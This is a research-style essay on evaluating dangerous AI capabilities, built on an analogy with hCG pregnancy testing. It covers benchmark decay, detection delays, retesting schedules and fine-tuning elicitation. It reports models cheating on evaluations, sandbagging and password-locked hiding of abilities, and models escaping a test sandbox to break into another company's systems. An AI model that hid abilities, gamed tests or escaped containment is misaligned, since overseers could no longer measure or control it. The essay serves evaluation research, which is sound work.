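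*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes judging an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced group could get from it through fine-tuning. Such a model would then cross a danger threshold at a lower release-day score than a closed model would. The principle is sound, but how much lower that score should be depends on future methods, so any particular number is a guess.

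### Results that arrive after the model has been replaced

While Active Site's beginners were working in the laboratory in the summer of 2025, AI companies released four new frontier models. Righetti, who helped run the trial, argues in an essay for METR that such studies don't fit commercial release schedules. A company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The trial took eight weeks of laboratory work, and a team of four spent more than a year on the project.

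The trial's findings about people will stay useful longer than its findings about models. Righetti points out that experts had disagreed widely about what beginners could do without AI, and that the trial gave them a baseline. If a later trial finds a gain of 15 percentage points with newer models, researchers can compare that result with the baseline.

He proposes running such trials about twice a year, alongside the benchmark tests that companies run on every model, to check whether the benchmarks are still a good guide. He argues that money is less of an obstacle than finding skilled organisers. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for the LAB-Bench benchmark, and most of the trial's cost is fixed, so testing another model in it would add little.

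Righetti limits his proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse. If a trial shows that a closed model needs stronger safeguards, the company can add them. A few months of extra risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The result would come too late for an open-weight model. He also wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because building them can take months.

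Outside reviews can also be late. METR said on November 5, 2026 that Anthropic's models from mid-July, about 16 weeks earlier, might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

### Scores that outlast their meaning

Once the best models approach full marks on a benchmark, it can no longer measure much progress, but people may keep using it. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer by searching the web, came out in 2023, and models reached human level within a year. LAB-Bench came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview was scoring 75% on the benchmark's questions about faulty laboratory instructions, close to the 79% experts scored with internet access. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reports that Anthropic was nevertheless using GPQA to assess biological ability, and that OpenAI was using both benchmarks.

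The meaning of a score can also change because the test has changed. OpenAI still uses ProtocolQA, a set of questions about problems in laboratory procedures. GPT-6 Astra scored 45% on it in 2026, while o1-preview had scored 75% two years earlier. The drop is much more likely to come from OpenAI using a harder question format than from a decline in ability. A trend that mixes the two versions would not show how ability has changed.

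There can still be good reasons to keep an old test. The gpt-oss model card mentions a recommendation to drop ProtocolQA from OpenAI's thresholds because the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test measured the same thing, so removing it would have left a major gap.

Comparisons with people go out of date too. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools slowed experienced software developers down. The repeat study, included in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), used newer tools, but more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. That probably made the tools look less useful than they were, because people who benefit most from AI have the most reason to stay away. METR thinks the tools had become more helpful by then, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much. So the early 2025 result is out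 of date, and running the same experiment again isn't enough to replace it.

### Harm that comes too late to correct the test

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial exposed a bad surrogate in about ten months because the researchers counted deaths. Nobody is running an equivalent study for biological weapons. Eighteen months after Anthropic added precautionary safeguards to Claude Opus 4, researchers were still reanalysing a trial that used harmless materials to work out what models of that generation could do.

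Even years without an attack would say little about whether the tests were right. Suppose that the chance of a major outbreak in any year is 0.3% if models lack the dangerous capability and 1.5% if they have it. These numbers are invented. The likelihood ratio for one quiet year is then

0.985 ÷ 0.997 ≈ 0.99,

and for ten quiet years it is still about 0.89. Someone who began with even odds that the models were dangerous would, after a decade of peace, put the chance at 47%. A quiet record is also hard to interpret because safeguards may have prevented an attack that the model could have supported.

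Feedback comes sooner in cybersecurity, where attacks are more common. Bengio and colleagues cite growing evidence from AI companies that criminals and government-linked groups use AI in real attacks. But for risks in general, they describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may choose measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence.

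### Reading the rate of rise

Doctors can often learn more from two hCG tests than from one. A single blood level of 100 IU/L could come from a healthy early pregnancy or from one that has already failed. In early pregnancy, hCG typically doubles every 1.4 to 2.1 days, so the level should reach roughly 190 to 270 IU/L two days later. A falling level would suggest the pregnancy had ended, while a slow rise would call for further checks, including for an ectopic pregnancy.

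Testers can read a series of AI results in the same way. METR's time horizon suits this because, unlike a percentage score, it can keep doubling. The table uses estimates listed by Understanding AI, and the last column is calculated from neighbouring rows.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
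| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

*METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, compared with seven months in METR's original estimate. It warns that the tasks cover only coding, where companies have concentrated their efforts, though a broader index also shows progress speeding up in 2024. Later measurements became much less certain. For example, METR had trouble with cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol.

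If a capability doubles every D months and testers measure it every k months, then between tests it grows by a factor of

2^(k ÷ D).

The doubling times below are illustrative, not estimates for any dangerous capability.

| Time between tests | Doubles every 7 months | Doubles every 4 months | Doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
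| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times | 64 times |

If the doubling time halves, the growth factor between tests is squared. A schedule that seems cautious when progress is slow can therefore quickly become inadequate. Testers who tested every six months would then need to test every three to keep growth between tests below a factor of 2.8.

Two measurements are a poor basis for estimating a trend. Suppose a capability grows 2.8 times in six months, but each measurement could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. The measured growth could then be between about 1.3 and 6.4 times, implying a doubling time between 18 months and just over two months. More tests would narrow the range if their errors differed from one test to the next. But the errors won't average out if every test uses the same small token budget, because testers underestimate the newest models most when the budget is small.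 McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing generations of models over the same wide range of budgets.

### When the rate itself changes

A trend is useful for planning only while it lasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that the company seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

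Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's internal version of an index combining many benchmarks were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

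These differences matter a great deal for a testing schedule. Suppose a capability had been doubling every four months, and its doubling rate now rises in proportion to the index.

| Increase in the rate of progress | Growth between six-monthly tests |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8 times |
| 1.4 times | 4.3 times |
| 1.9 times | 7.2 times |
| 2.8 times | 18 times |

A tester who relied on the old trend would expect the first figure. The table shows how sensitive the calculation is. It doesn't show how fast any danger is growing, because dangerous capabilities may not follow the index at all and METR's result concerns tasks with clear answers.

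METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the faster progress. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The public can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The rate could change again in either direction. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI-assisted progress could compound, since better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. It also notes that improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so AI would have to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment.

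Anthropic's safety policy now treats the rate of progress as a warning sign in itself. According to Cotra, under the July 2026 version the company meets a threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. She thought METR's findings showed that the company had already met it. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

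### How testing falls behind

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this problem. They place dangerous capabilities on a single scale of severity. Testers have tests for various levels on the scale, and they estimate the danger as the highest level at which an AI model passes. Because some tests fail to detect capabilities the model has, the estimate is usually too low.

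Let y* be the threshold that worries the testers, y the true level of danger, and r the rate at which tests detect danger per level of the scale. If r is constant, the chance that the testers have not yet noticed the crossing is

e^(−r × (y − y*)).

The further AI systems go past the threshold, the lower the chance of missing that they have crossed it, because more tests have a chance to catch them. In the paper's main example, the threshold is at level 5 and the scale ends at level 10. The results imply a rate of about 2 for strong testing and 0.5 for weak testing, and the rate drops to 0.1 where testers have built few tests.

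| Testing | Chance of never noticing the crossing | Average delay if they notice |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | under 0.01% | 0.5 levels |
| Weak at every level | 8% | 1.5 levels |
| Strong up to level 6, very little above | 9% | just under 0.5 levels |
| Weak up to level 6, very little above | 41% | 1.3 levels |

The average delay can be misleading on its own because it leaves out crossings that testers never notice. It is shorter in the last row than in the second only because testers in the last row who don't notice the crossing early will probably never notice it.

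Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests for the level testers think models have reached and tests built around a distant threshold, because they find it risky to rely on either kind alone. Testers who build only the first kind will fall further behind if they have underestimated the models. If they build only the second, they won't see models approaching the threshold and may have no response ready.

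Competition worsens the problem in their simulations. Companies invest in tests at first, then cut back as the rewards for a quick release grow. The early tests keep working for a while, so the danger seems well understood until models become too capable for them to measure. Faster progress could have a similar effect even if spending stayed the same. If a fixed budget for new tests had to cover twice as many levels, the rate for weak testing would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and the chance of never noticing the crossing would rise from 8% to 29%.

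The model leaves out false positives, which are common in real tests. It also treats tests at different levels as independent, although a single cause, such as sandbagging, could make them all fail. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate the detection rates of real tests, so the percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts.

### How often developers must retest

Few rules require testing at fixed intervals. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but found that most risk management was still voluntary and only a few jurisdictions had begun to require parts of it by law.

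Some rules set a schedule for reports instead of tests. Companies can sign the European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to update their safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions. A California law passed the same year requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A company could meet either deadline without repeating all its capability tests.

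Company frameworks have more often linked testing to progress. In its original 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase in *effective compute* and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase, or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Both companies have since revised these documents.

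Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. Unlike a six-month deadline, a rule based on effective compute requires tests sooner when those methods improve faster. But effective compute is hard to measure, and outsiders may improve a model without telling the developer. Davidson and colleagues estimated that most single enhancements improved a model more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. A smaller increase would have triggered a full assessment at Anthropic.

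Google DeepMind also planned to set its early warnings low enough to leave a safety buffer until the next round of tests. If tests are six months apart and a capability doubles every four months, the warning has to be set at about 35% of the dangerous level. If the capability doubled every two months, the warning would have to be set at 12.5%, and many more models that are harmless would trigger it.

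## Where does the pregnancy-test analogy break down?

Written out as an argument, the comparison between pregnancy tests and capability tests has five premises:

1. The condition is definite. A woman is pregnant or she isn't, and a model has a dangerous capability or it doesn't.
2. The condition produces the marker.
3. The subject doesn't respond to the test.
4. Testing leaves the condition unchanged.
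5. People can check the marker against a reference standard, the best available way of establishing the truth, in many cases.

None of the five conditions holds completely for AI. If they all did, we could read a benchmark score much as we read a test strip. Each lesson from pregnancy testing depends on only some of them, so finding out exactly where each condition fails helps show which lessons still apply.

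### A capability comes in degrees

Pregnancy is a yes-or-no condition that can be diagnosed without knowing what resources a woman has, but whether an AI capability is dangerous depends on what its user already has. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the problem as a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular person or group. The ladder is what they already have, such as money, expertise and equipment, and AI can add some of the missing rungs. A model that explains uranium enrichment is little use to someone without centrifuges, but it might save time for a state that has them.

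How much AI appears to help depends as much on the outcome measured as on the user. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for producing a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In Active Site's trial, where beginners had to do the laboratory work, AI made no significant difference. CSIS also describes experts with specially trained models and a laboratory who used AI to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested nearly 300 and got 16 working viruses.

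A dangerous-capability test has no defined sensitivity or specificity until someone specifies which users a dangerous model could help. Suppose ten models take a benchmark and six score high. If those six are exactly the ones that could help a trained biologist, the test has made no errors. If the question is which models could help a beginner, and only two of the six high scorers and none of the others could, the same scores give four false positives among eight negatives, a specificity of 50%.

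Pregnancy has unclear cases too, such as very early losses and molar pregnancies, in which the placenta grows abnormally. Doctors handle these cases by specifying what they are testing for, and AI developers do the same when they define a threshold by what a novice with basic training could do. But unclear cases are exceptions in pregnancy testing, while in AI testing they include most of the models anyone is worried about. The correct answer for an AI model can also change without any change to the model, for example when a software company fixes a flaw that the model could exploit.

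### Most AI tests measure prerequisites

hCG is an effect of pregnancy, and a positive result is convincing because very little else produces the hormone. Most AI proxy tests measure something that a model would need before it could help cause harm, such as an understanding of why experiments fail. In this respect they are more like home ovulation tests, which detect the hormone LH. A woman who doesn't ovulate in a given month can't conceive naturally that month, but many women ovulate every month without becoming pregnant.

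If a dangerous capability requires some other property, a model without that property can't have the capability, but a model with the property may or may not have it.

A perfect test of a true prerequisite has a sensitivity of 100%, so failing it rules the capability out. How much a pass raises the probability that a model is dangerous depends on how many harmless models also have the prerequisite. If half of them do, the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, and a pass raises a 10% probability to 18%. If nine in ten do, it rises only to 11%. Testing several prerequisites helps less than one might expect, because a generally able model tends to have them all and may still be unable to combine them.

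A missing prerequisite rules out an outcome only if the outcome can't happen without it. A woman who doesn't ovulate can still become pregnant with a donated egg. Barnett and Thiergart worry about similar alternative routes in AI, especially for a model acting by itself. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, they also point out that a model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might learn what it lacks from information it encounters during the task.

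Testers can find out whether a model lacks a skill or only something the skill depends on. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, proposes measuring success at a task in three ways: with no help, with correct answers to the preliminary steps, and with wrong ones. Suppose a model diagnoses 20% of failed experiments from photographs, but 70% when also given an accurate description of each one. Its main weakness is reading the photographs, so an attacker who can describe what they show would get a success rate closer to 70%. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* similarly recommends giving the model the steps that the attacker could do alone, so that failing at those steps doesn't hide the help it could give with the rest.

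Some AI tests do measure an effect of the capability they test for. A working attack on real software is a product of hacking ability, and a model is unlikely to produce one without it. So the analogy works best in cybersecurity and worst for the question sets that developers use in biology. hCG isn't purely an effect of pregnancy either, since it maintains the progesterone that an early pregnancy needs to survive.

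### Models and developers respond to tests

A model may recognise a test and behave differently, whereas an embryo makes the same amount of hCG whether or not anyone tests for it. There is still little evidence, though, that models deliberately underperform in ordinary testing.

A model can also interfere with the test. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models taking an internal hacking test had used a previously unknown flaw to break out of their isolated environment. They reached the internet and got into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they found information that helped them cheat. A score obtained that way is useless as a measure of hacking ability, but the break-in was stronger evidence of that ability than a high score would have been.

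Developers also respond to tests, sometimes unintentionally. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally dangerous versions of a model, and their scores on a hazardous biology test differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of two points. The lowest of the 20 scores will typically be nearly four points below the average. If the developer releases that version because it looks safest, the reported score will show an improvement that doesn't exist.

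*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that developers could also hide an ability by accident, because a shallow attempt to remove dangerous knowledge may only stop the model from showing it. A dishonest developer could do this on purpose. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares such deliberate hiding to how Volkswagen hid its cars' high emissions from regulators.

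The best reply is that people can interfere with pregnancy tests too. A woman who wants a negative result can water down her urine or hand in someone else's, and a clinic that suspects this can supervise the sample or test her blood. Hiding an ability may be hard for a model, too. According to *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, the gap in a model's abilities may look suspicious if it underperforms on only a few tasks, and ordinary training will probably remove the habit if it underperforms on many. This is less reassuring for abilities that nobody knows how to predict, because testers wouldn't recognise a low score as odd. Testers also have no equivalent of a blood test, whose result the patient can't easily alter. The closest is further training, which has its own problem.

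### Training can create what it is supposed to reveal

The analogy breaks down when testers fine-tune a model, because fine-tuning can add the ability they are testing for. Switching to a more sensitive strip doesn't add hormone to a woman's urine, and similarly, giving a model more tokens or better tools doesn't change its weights. But testers often fine-tune a model on examples of a task to get its best performance, which does change the weights. If the score then rises, the model may have had the ability all along or may have just learned it. The testers work on a copy, so the original is unchanged, but they can't be sure that the copy's score describes the original.

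Greenblatt and colleagues use the task of translating single French words to illustrate the difference between revealing an ability and supplying it. If a model translates well when told to act as a professional translator, it has the ability, even if it does badly without that instruction. If it translates well only when the prompt contains a French–English dictionary, the prompt has supplied the ability. Fine-tuning could do either, and the score alone doesn't show which.

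In 2024, several developers were planning to use fine-tuning to uncover hidden abilities, but there were few natural examples to test this on. Greenblatt and colleagues made their own by training models to perform well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They knew the ability was there because the models still performed well when given the password. They then tried to recover it without the password.

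On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Training on one subject usually restored performance on the others too, even when each had a different password. Demonstrations by a mediocre model restored only part of the hidden performance.

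The researchers also tried rewarding the model for correct answers without showing it any. This recovered most of its coding ability but worked much less well in mathematics, because the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

A password is a simple switch, and an ability hidden for another reason may be harder to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues needed two to four times as much data to unlock some very small models when they had locked them from the start of training instead of afterwards. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with a stronger lock that disrupts a model's internal processing. Combinations of methods still worked quite well for multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, but Hofstätter and colleagues report that only methods involving training recovered coding ability.

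These experiments show that fine-tuning can reveal an ability a model already has, but they provide much less evidence about how fine-tuning affects a model that isn't hiding anything. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tested both kinds of model. One correct demonstration restored full performance in every model that was hiding an ability, but it sometimes also raised the scores of honest models. Even when the testers were allowed to use training, they misclassified three of the five models in the final round.

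### Ways of telling revealing from teaching

Evaluators can train a model on some tasks and test it on others, so that it can't have learned the tested tasks directly. But Redwood Research points out that a model might underperform only on the tested tasks. This happened in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, where training the models on tasks where they weren't underperforming did not bring out their hidden capabilities on other tasks.

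Another approach is to measure how much the model had to learn. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, do this by counting bits. If a model gives the correct answer a probability p, that answer costs −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. The researchers add up the cost of every training example, each measured just before the model learns from it. They then subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

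information absorbed = total cost during training − (number of examples × final cost per example).

Suppose two models each train on 100 four-option questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits per question, and end with a loss of 0.5 bits. The first reaches 0.5 bits after four questions, so it absorbs about 4 × 1.5 = 6 bits. The second improves steadily over all 100 questions, so it absorbs about 100 × 0.75 = 75 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but training probably just selected among abilities the first model already had, while the second model was learning something new.

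Donoway and colleagues report early experimental support for this. After they taught a model multiplication in a different notation, it needed 10 to 100 times less information to do the target task. However, the measure depends on the training method and can't distinguish understanding from a shortcut. A model could also learn a new skill from a few bits if the skill were simple enough.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures the size of the change instead. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning. So few weights seem unlikely to hold much of a new skill, so much of the ability was probably there already.

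There may be no sharp line between revealing an ability and creating one. A language model gives almost every possible answer some probability, so strictly speaking it can already produce almost anything. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore ask what a model can produce in practice, with limited attempts and computing power. On their account, training reveals an ability if it makes answers the model could already produce in practice more frequent, and creates one if it brings new answers within reach.

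A common kind of training rewards good answers while holding the model close to its starting point. In the ideal case, it changes the odds of a right answer against a wrong one as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(reward difference ÷ β),

where a larger β holds the model closer. If the reward difference is 1 and β is 0.1, the odds rise about 22,000-fold. A right answer that the model used to give once in 1,000 attempts will then appear about 96% of the time. On a benchmark this would look like a new ability, although a few thousand attempts would almost certainly have produced the answer before. An answer that the model gave once in a trillion attempts would still almost never appear.

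### Capability depends on the budget

This suggests defining the target condition instead as C(model, budget), the best performance that someone can get from a model with a given amount of money, time, computing power and skill. Fine-tuning then counts as part of the budget, whether it reveals an ability or teaches one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a narrower version, classifying tasks by how likely a model is to solve them within a limit on computing power. The table shows two invented models.

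| Budget | Success with model A | Success with model B |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10% | 10% |
| $10,000 | 75% | 12% |
| $1 million | 80% | 80% |

Model A has a hidden ability that is cheap to bring out, while model B can gain the same ability only through expensive training. A tester can't tell them apart by spending $100, which is too little to produce the ability in either model, or $1 million, which is enough to produce it in both. With an unlimited budget, it is meaningless to ask whether an attacker could get the ability from a particular model, because the attacker could train a new one from scratch. Test results should also be compared with what an attacker could achieve on the same budget without the model, using whatever else is available.

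McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve like this for computing power instead of a single score. The curve would show what almost anyone could do with a little computing power and what well-resourced groups could do with a lot. The difference can be considerable. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, raising the token limit from one million to ten million improved performance on one software benchmark by about 25%.

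Testers have to decide how much money a real attacker would have. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* gives some inflation-adjusted figures in 2026 dollars. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost about $900,000. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent about $69 million making the nerve agent sarin. Most of the European plots were far simpler than a biological attack, so they may be a poor guide to what one would cost.

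Even a small budget of $1,000 would pay for around 100 of AISI's hacking runs with the 50-million-token limit, which cost about $10 each. Lack of skill is more likely to hold back an attacker with that budget than the price of tokens.

A budget also has several parts, and someone can have a lot of one and little of another. The taxonomy gives the example of a radicalised microbiology graduate student with months to spare and a university laboratory, but less than $1,000 and little experience with AI. A criminal gang of five might have up to $1 million and good technical skills, but only a few days and little knowledge of its target. Testing for the student requires participants who know biology and tasks that involve planning, while testing for the gang requires a series of sessions and questions that show whether the model can fill the gaps in the gang's knowledge.

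Under one developer's policy, testing effort should reflect the resources of likely attackers, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The review gives the developer 75% on this point but recommends that it specify those resources. Redwood Research suggests directly comparing the labour and skill of testers and attackers. A team of 100 full-time testers probably outmatches any terrorist working alone, but not the whole community of people who modify open-weight models.

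Training a copy of the model doesn't spoil the measurement if capability means what an attacker could get from the released model, because the attacker could train a copy too. This definition is the best defence of the analogy on this point. If only the developer can fine-tune the model, testers should either test without fine-tuning or treat the result as an upper estimate.

The defence doesn't work for a model that might cause harm by itself. That model won't have had the testers' extra training, so it still matters whether the training revealed an ability or taught one. Barnett and Thiergart add that fine-tuning may miss an ability that exceeds what people can do, because nobody can supply the demonstrations.

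### There are few known cases to check against

An ultrasound or a birth eventually shows who was pregnant, so researchers can check earlier test results against the outcomes in thousands of women. AI testers have only a small number of advanced models, many of them closely related, and no observed outcomes for the worst harms. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that this evidence will improve in time, because there may not be many more generations of models before a dangerous one arrives.

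Testers can build models to serve as known cases, as in the password experiments. Kaur calls these models positive controls. But testers need many of them to show that a method is reliable. Two of the five models in the final round of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* were hiding an ability, and both came from the same original model. At 95% confidence, a method that succeeds on two models out of two could still have a true success rate as low as 22%, and showing that the rate is at least 95% would take 59 successes in a row. A hospital could collect urine from 59 pregnant women within days, but nobody has 59 independent AI models with a known dangerous capability.

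A model built to hide an ability so that testers can check their method may also differ from one that hides an ability without being built to. Similarly, a laboratory can check a strip by adding hCG to clean water, which shows that the chemistry works but not that the strip will detect a real pregnancy. Harmless models are even harder to obtain, because someone has to know that they are harmless. Kaur suggests that testers who can't measure their method's false-alarm rate should at least estimate an upper limit for it, which gives a cautious estimate of how strong a negative result is as evidence.

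Doctors cannot always check a pregnancy test against independent evidence. When an embryo dies within days of implanting, hCG is often the only evidence that it existed. But this problem affects only the first days of a pregnancy, and better evidence arrives soon afterwards if the pregnancy continues. Testers of AI systems can often check a cybersecurity result against real software, but to check a result about biological weapons they would have to wait for an event they are trying to prevent.

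### Which lessons survive

The most general lesson from hCG is that a marker and its target condition can change separately and at different times. This lesson doesn't depend on any of the five premises, only on the marker and the condition being different things, as they are in nearly all AI testing. Other lessons need to be applied to AI more carefully.

| Where the analogy fails | What no longer follows | What still follows |
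|---|---|---|
| A capability comes in degrees | A test has one accuracy figure that applies to every user | Testers must define the target condition before they read the marker |
| Most tests measure prerequisites | A high score confirms the capability, as a positive strip usually confirms a pregnancy | A low score counts against the capability if the prerequisite is truly necessary |
| Models and developers respond | Repeating a test makes its result more trustworthy | A surprising result calls for a different kind of test, as it did for the woman whose own antibodies produced a false hCG reading |
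| Training can create an ability | The score after training describes the model before it | A negative result means little without the test's detection limit, which for AI is the budget |
| There are few known cases | Testers can calculate the chance that a model is dangerous from its score | A result is evidence only if it is more likely in one kind of model than in the other |

The loss in the last row is serious because, without known cases, testers have to guess the numbers they need to calculate a likelihood ratio. Suppose they think a benchmark flags somewhere between 60% and 95% of dangerous models and between 30% and 60% of harmless ones. If it flags 95% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones, the likelihood ratio for a low score is 0.05 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.07, which would cut the odds of danger to about a fourteenth. If it flags 60% of both, the ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.40, or 1, and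 a low score would not change the odds.

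## Which checks would make a proxy more trustworthy?

A doctor can find out that a particular hCG result is wrong without knowing how often the test errs. The same approach is useful for AI testers, who rarely have enough known cases to calculate an error rate.

The first clue that a hormone reading is false is usually that it doesn't fit the patient's condition or earlier readings, and *Spurious Serum Hormone Immunoassay Results* (Braunstein, 2022) advises doctors to suspect such readings. In the woman whose own antibodies produced a false positive, the mismatch was that her hCG at first barely changed.

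Racek and colleagues list four checks in the order American obstetricians recommend: testing the urine, which the interfering antibodies can't enter; trying a kit without mouse antibodies; diluting the blood in steps; and adding a substance that disables the interfering antibodies. The patient's doctors had skipped the urine test, the easiest of the four. When a laboratory added the disabling substance to her blood, the reading on the original assay fell from 2,265 IU/L to less than 1.2 IU/L.

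Most of these checks have a counterpart in AI testing, as do two others from medicine, the blank sample and the ultrasound scan.

| Clinical check | What it can reveal | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Second assay | An error peculiar to one kit | A differently built test of the same skill |
| Blocking substance | A reading caused by a known interference | The same test with a suspected shortcut removed |
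| Dilution | Interference, or too much hormone for the kit | A change in test conditions that should shift the score predictably |
| Blank sample | A reading with no hormone present | The test without its question, or with an agent that does nothing |
| Ultrasound | The pregnancy itself | A trial with people, or direct observation of the task |

### A second test with different weaknesses

A second test is a useful check only if it doesn't share the flaw that skewed the first. If the correct answers in two multiple-choice benchmarks tend to be the longest, a model can score well on both by picking the longest option. Changing the format, as O'Brien and colleagues did by hiding the answer options, is a better check.

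Evaluators can check for memorised answers by testing a model on new, private questions. Open Philanthropy, which funded several benchmarks that governments have used to test new models, asked applicants in 2025 to keep some questions private and measure the difference between scores on the private and published sets. If a model gets 80% on the published questions and 60% on equally hard private ones, familiarity probably accounts for about 20 points. This comparison would not reveal a shortcut that works on both sets, because the shortcut would raise both scores.

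Removing a suspected shortcut can greatly change a result. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for finding flaws in tests of AI agents. Applying it to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points, an improvement that security experts confirmed.

When two tests disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. The blocking substance showed which was wrong for the woman's blood because it removed one specific cause and the high reading disappeared. AI testers can similarly change one feature of an evaluation at a time.

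### Changing the conditions

If a laboratory dilutes a blood sample to half strength, the hormone reading should halve. *On the Effect of Heterophilic Antibodies on Serum Levels of Cardiac Troponins* (2022) recommends three or four successive dilutions and treats a disproportionate fall, or a rise, as a sign of interfering antibodies.

Dilution also exposes the hook effect, in which too much hormone makes a reading falsely low. Suppose a sample contains 800,000 IU/L and the assay works only up to 10,000. The undiluted sample might read 3,000. It would read 8,000 if diluted 100-fold and 4,000 if diluted 200-fold. Multiplying each diluted reading by its dilution factor gives 800,000 both times, so the laboratory can trust that figure and discard the 3,000 reading.

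Raising the token limit, as AISI did with its hacking tasks, is the AI version with the best evidence behind it.

For multiple-choice questions, testers can add wrong options. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random among n options, it should score

k + (1 − k) ÷ n.

If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 55% with four options means it knows 40% of the answers, and it should score 46% with ten options. If it scores only 30%, something besides knowledge and random guessing probably raised the first score. The new options might also have made the questions harder, so testers would need to try the ten-option version on people who know the subject.

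In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) showed Gemini 2.5 Pro four answer options without the question: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. The question asked which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat. The model correctly chose the engine because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

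Testers can check the scoring program in the same way. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes replaying a recorded success on τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. The recording scored 1, then correctly scored 0 after the researchers corrupted one database entry in it. This check takes very little compute because it needs no new model runs.

Zhu and colleagues also recommend checking for agents that do worse on easy tasks than on hard ones. A mistake may have made the easy tasks impossible, or the agent may have found a shortcut on the hard ones.

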